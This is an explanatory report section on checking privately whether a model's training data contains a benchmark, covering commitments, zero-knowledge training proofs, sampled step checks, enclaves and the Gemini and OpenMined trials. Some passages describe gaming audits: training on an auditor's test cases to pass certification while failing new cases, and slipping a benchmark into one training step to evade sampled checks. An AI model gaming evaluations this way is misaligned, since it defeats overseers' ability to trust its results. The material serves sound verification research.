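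The third party would learn less from the access pattern alone than the server did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the queries returned between 78 and 99 percent of the records at least once. If each of A's items returned 100 documents, the third party would see at most 100,000 identifiers, or one in 10,000 of B's documents. Two of A's items might return no documents in common even if both were about the same subject. But a third party that holds the encrypted vectors doesn't depend on the access pattern.

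Naming the groups would require some known examples, which public web text could supply. Outsiders cannot measure how much the two corpora overlap, but A and B have probably trained on many of the same web pages, and anyone can download much of that text. A, B or the third party could therefore probably obtain the plain text of many documents in the encrypted collection.

An attacker who has the text also has to know which encrypted vector belongs to it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a database of scientific papers that keeps their public identifiers, which would make the link obvious. B could avoid this by using random identifiers and uploading its documents in random order. But B would still know which vector belongs to which document, and could give the third party as many pairs as it wanted.

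The same pairs could expose A's questions. A and B have to use the same scale and shuffling, so whatever the third party learned about the transformation from public web pages would also apply to A's unpublished items. The third party could then recover approximate embeddings of those items and try to turn them into text. No one has tested the two steps together on SAP, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can recover much of the wording even when the embedding has small errors.

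*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* advises limiting how much an attacker can observe under one key. A and B could do this by choosing new secrets for every check, which would stop an attacker from collecting pairs over several checks. Within a single check, however, a billion vectors would share the same transformation, and 400 pairs would be only four in ten million of them.

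## Real inputs and trusted computation: commitments, proofs and secure enclaves

Like the trusted referee, all the methods so far compare only the data that A and B choose to enter. If B leaves out the documents that contain A's items, the comparison finds no match. B could do this by accident, since a company with many teams and datasets could easily overlook a dataset, much as Olmo 3's developers missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in their reinforcement learning data.

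A can draw conclusions about B's model from the result only if the comparison covers everything the model trained on and the model is the one A tests. Commitments and cryptographic proofs address these two conditions. Secure enclaves mainly help A and B know what program handled their data.

### Commitments

A commitment is a published value that binds a party to its data without revealing the data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a locked box. B gives A the box now and the key later, and can't change the contents in between.

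The usual way to make a commitment is to hash the data together with a long random number. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, does this with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Without the random number, A could test guesses about the data by hashing them. B can't open the commitment to different data later, because nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

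B can commit to a whole corpus with a Merkle tree. B hashes each document, then hashes the digests in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single 32-byte value remains. To show later that a document belongs to the committed corpus, B reveals the document and one digest from each level of the tree. For a billion documents, that means 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte.

Benchmark owners can publish commitments too. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, gives a SHA-256 hash that fixes the numbers in its 1,200 hidden test items, and other hashes that fix the items' wording and the grading software. If the developers changed an item after seeing a model's answers, the hashes would no longer match.

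Commitments also allow spot checks. In a scheme that Rajore and colleagues describe, the benchmark's owner commits to each item separately, and an auditor picks some at random for the owner to open. If less than 95 percent of the benchmark were good, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items would all be good is at most about 0.6 percent. In authorized PSI, an auditor approves every one of A's entries, to keep out texts that only probe B's data. With spot checks, A would show the auditor only 100 of its 1,000 items, but up to 50 of the others could still be probes.

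Spot checks don't detect omissions, because an auditor who opens a random sample of B's documents sees only what B put into the committed corpus. The commitment doesn't prevent omissions, because B can commit to a cleaned copy of its data and train on the original. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its commitments show that nobody has altered the records, but not that the training happened as the records describe.

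### Proving what a model trained on

To close this gap, B would have to prove that it trained its model on the committed data and nothing else. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can already certify that each step of a training run used the committed data and weights. Fine-tuning is the natural starting point because it can leave the large base model fixed and change only a small add-on.

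*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what a developer would publish for each run, including a commitment to the dataset, hashes of the starting and finished models, and a proof that connects them. This could show A which dataset B used for fine-tuning. But the starting model is represented only by a hash, so the proof doesn't cover the text used to train it before fine-tuning.

Proving a whole pretraining run this way is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. If B trained on 4 million tokens per step, its trillion tokens would take 250,000 steps. At 15 minutes per step, the proof would take about seven years, and B's model would be much larger than VGG-11.

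### Checking a sample of the steps

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid most of this cost by checking only a random sample of steps. Their software runs alongside the training program and builds up a certificate of the run. For each step, it does the following:

1. It records short fingerprints of the model's state and of the batch of text before the step.
2. It records fingerprints of the model's state after the step.
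3. It uses these records to draw a random number, which decides whether to check the step.
4. If the draw selects the step, it repeats the calculation with the declared text and compares the result with the record.

The steps to be checked are drawn only after the trainer has committed to the outcome, so the trainer can't know which steps will go unchecked and cheat only on those. The certificate also contains a hash of every sequence of tokens of a fixed length in the training text. A verifier can use these hashes to look up any passage of at least that length, but only word for word, so a paraphrase of one of A's items wouldn't match.

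The system supports inclusion queries, which check whether a text was in the training data, and exclusion queries, which check whether it was absent. Inclusion queries guard against undeclared additions, such as test items, and exclusion queries guard against a trainer who falsely claims to have withheld a text. A verifier with access to the model and the training data can rely on both, but one with only the final model's weights is protected only against undeclared additions.

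Liu and Sharma do not claim either protection for a model that outsiders can reach only through an API, the interface customers use to send it prompts. If outsiders could reach B's model only this way, B would have to give a verifier the model's final weights and the state from which training started.

The certificate would also reveal a lot about B's corpus. Anyone who has it can hash a guess and look for a match, just as if B had published a list of ordinary hashes. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard does this by comparing the hashes in each certificate with those of known corpora, and shows which corpora it finds and how much of the text they account for.

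Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it made training up to 19 percent slower and used up to 11 percent more memory. Replaying 1 percent of the training steps almost always caught undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for corrupting a model with planted text.

Contamination can involve fewer steps than that. If B uses undeclared text in *k* steps and the software replays 1 percent of all steps at random, the chance of catching at least one of them is

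1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The chance of detection is 1 percent for one step, about 10 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. A's benchmark is about 100,000 tokens, so it would fit into a single step of 4 million tokens, and B could train on it once with a 99 percent chance of not being detected. A single copy might not raise B's score much, though Schaeffer and colleagues found that the benefit grows with model size. Replaying more steps would make detection more likely but slow the training further.

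The trainer must also be unable to tamper with the software that makes the certificate, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines. In the fast version, Liu and Sharma use an obfuscated program and assume the trainer can't alter or imitate it. Their formal proofs assume a cryptographically secure link instead, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly.

### Proofs about the finished model

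Other researchers prove something about the finished model instead of its training. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) does this for Min-K%, a test of whether a model has seen a text before. The test takes the tokens in the text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities and averages their log probabilities. If even these tokens are fairly likely, the model has probably seen the text. The zero-knowledge proof reveals only whether the average is above a threshold, and hides the average itself and the model.

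Proving this last calculation takes about 3 seconds for texts of up to 4,096 tokens. But B must also prove that the probabilities came from its model, which takes much longer. With only 16 tokens of text, Yoon and colleagues needed about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about 526 seconds for a larger one.

Even a flawless proof would show only that B computed the score correctly, not what was in the corpus. The score has the same weaknesses as other contamination tests that use only the model. In particular, a low score doesn't show that a text was absent. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a separate test for absence, but that test also relies on the model's outputs. B would also have to run its model on A's items to produce the proof, so A would have to reveal them.

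Liang and colleagues' own method has the same drawback. The trainer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then reveals some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. Because the trainer commits first, it can't adapt the model to the test, but once B has seen A's items, A can't safely use them on B's next model.

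### When a valid proof gives false assurance

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong if the trainer sees the test first. In its example, an insurer saves money by denying claims and has to prove to an auditor that its model is accurate. The insurer trains the model on the auditor's test cases with the correct decisions, and on slightly altered copies of them that are all marked "deny". The model then gets the test cases right and denies nearly everything else.

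In one experiment, a model passed an audit with more than 99 percent accuracy but scored less than 30 percent on new cases of the same kind. Luck and colleagues explain the attack with decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and report that it also works on other kinds of model. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't detect the attack, because the insurer can add more copies of the test cases until the two sets look alike.

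The attack doesn't break any cryptography. The insurer did train the model on the data it committed to, so a proof of correct training would be valid. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allowed public test data.

The insurer's trick is deliberate benchmark contamination. Proving that the training was correct doesn't reveal it, so someone still has to compare the training data with the test. Luck and colleagues' remedy is to use test data that is independent of the model and its training data. For A and B, this means B should commit to its model and corpus before it learns anything about A's items. If B learns a substantial part of the benchmark during the check, A needs fresh items for the next model.

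### Secure enclaves and attestation

An enclave is the closest existing tool to the trusted referee. It can decrypt A's items and B's documents, compare them as ordinary text, release the agreed answer and delete the rest. Because its memory is encrypted, even the company that owns the machine shouldn't be able to read the texts.

A and B also need to know what program is running in the enclave, since a dishonest one could send B a copy of every item. Attestation is the procedure by which the processor proves this. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize the chip's signature. The procedure then works as follows:

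1. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next layer before running it.
2. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number from the person asking, which shows that the report is new.
3. A and B each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they have agreed to.
4. If everything matches, they send their data over a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.

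The hashes are useful only if A and B know what software they stand for. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who builds the program from it gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Otherwise, A can tell that the software hasn't changed but not what it does.

A and B still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of the chip's own software are secret. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider and a manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) also mention several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, which use indirect clues such as timing. They suggest that people who distrust one manufacturer could repeat a computation on several kinds of enclave. This would make the result more trustworthy but the data less safe, because one broken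 enclave would be enough to leak it.

Attestation doesn't solve the problem of omitted data either. The enclave can sign a hash of the corpus that B loaded, which A can compare with an earlier commitment, but it can't verify that the corpus includes all the data B used to train its model.

### The cost of running a model in an enclave

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues compared three ways to test a private model on a private benchmark. Their system could run the model on an ordinary machine belonging to a trusted third party, in an enclave, or under secure multi-party computation. In multi-party computation, the two owners' machines exchange encrypted data, and neither owner sees the other's input. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

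| Method | Time per sample | Traffic for 5,153 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 0.0530 s | 25.5 GB |
| Enclave | 0.0535 s | 25.5 GB |
| Cryptographic computation | 12.3 s | 199 TB |

The enclave added about 1 percent to the time, while the cryptographic method took more than 200 times as long and protected only against honest-but-curious parties.

Models run much more slowly in enclaves without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in one and got 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from the type of processor, since the compressed model ran at only 2.04 tokens per second on the same number of processor cores without an enclave.

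### Comparing texts by meaning

An enclave works on plain text, so a language model inside it can read both texts and decide whether they are duplicates, which fuzzy PSI can't do. In the earlier example, A's benchmark produced up to 500,000 candidate pairs. If each pair took as long as one sample in Rajore and colleagues' test, checking them all would take about seven hours in an enclave and 71 days under cryptographic computation. Real pairs would take longer, because those timings were for samples of only 100 tokens, and a reliable judge might need a larger model.

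In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe a system they built that compares private sets by meaning in this way. In one of their examples, three parties hold lists of drugs with no drug in common and use the model to find which classes of drugs they all prescribe. Duddu and He tested the system with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 250 Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories. The task was to find shared categories, which is easier than recognizing semantic duplicates because similar texts are often not duplicates.

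The enclave protects the texts while the model reads them, but the model can still repeat them in its answer. Duddu and He therefore trained the models to resist requests designed to extract private details. They also added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if it reveals too much. They report that very little private information leaked. A and B could avoid much of this risk by releasing only a count or a yes-or-no answer for each item, though even that reveals something, as with PSI.

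An observer outside the enclave might also learn something from its behavior. For example, a longer answer takes longer to produce, so Duddu and He make the model generate the same number of tokens every time. When the system searches a database, the model reads every record in a fixed order, so the access pattern is the same for every query. This worked for 1,000 passages, but having a language model read all of B's billion documents would take far more computation. Their study did not cover attacks on the enclave hardware itself.

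### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

A 2026 pilot by Trask and colleagues used such a system to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, encrypted the prompts and assessed the model's outputs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

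An outside evaluator would normally want to read all the code in the enclave, but some of Google's code is secret. The plan was to let each side black out parts of its code while software checked that the hidden parts called only approved functions that can't send data out. But Google's code used too many proprietary components to replace for the pilot, so AVERI couldn't inspect or check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

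In the pilot, outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Isaac and colleagues say in their announcement that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but that is true only if the uninspected code and Google's attestation service worked as they should. Google also owned both the model and the cloud that hosted the enclave, so AVERI had to trust the company from which it was hiding the prompts. None of this suggests that Google read them.

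Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing power does. A and B would also need the agreements and the review, though a program that only compares texts would be easier to inspect than the software that runs a frontier model.

Neither this pilot nor Rajore and colleagues' system searches a training corpus. Both can stop a test from leaking A's items to the model's owner, but A can't use them to find out whether those items were already in B's data.

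### Letting outsiders query a training set

*Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, describes a trial in which an outside evaluator queried a private training set hosted by EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. Most of the more than 200,000 documents were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied some that contained a lot of sensitive information about three biological agents. The evaluator, who could not read the documents, had to find out whether they contained information about these agents.

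The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents, and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI reviewed and approved the program, then ran it on the real documents. The program used TF-IDF, a standard search method that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

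| Query | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search worked well for "subtilis", probably because there are few other ways to write the name. For "RSV", about nine out of ten results were false alarms, and the search still missed 40 percent of the relevant documents. OpenMined suggests that searching by meaning would do better. The evaluators could calculate these figures because they knew which documents were relevant. In a real check, A wouldn't know what its search had missed, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure how well a method works before running it on hidden data.

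EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing them, and the evaluator received a summary, not the documents. Under the same arrangement, B, as the data owner, could stop a query that tried to copy its corpus or withhold a result that revealed a trade secret, but it could also withhold evidence of contamination.

The arrangement protects the corpus but not the benchmark. EleutherAI could read the search program, which was harmless because the queries were the names of well-known microbes. But if A put its evaluation items in the program, B would read them during the review.

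The trial also left open how an evaluator could verify the result. OpenMined writes that evaluators need to be confident that the search ran as agreed and on the promised data. Attestation can show which program ran and which file it ran on. B would still need a proof covering the training to show that the file held everything the model trained on. The fastest published system for such proofs has been tested only on models of up to 2 billion parameters.
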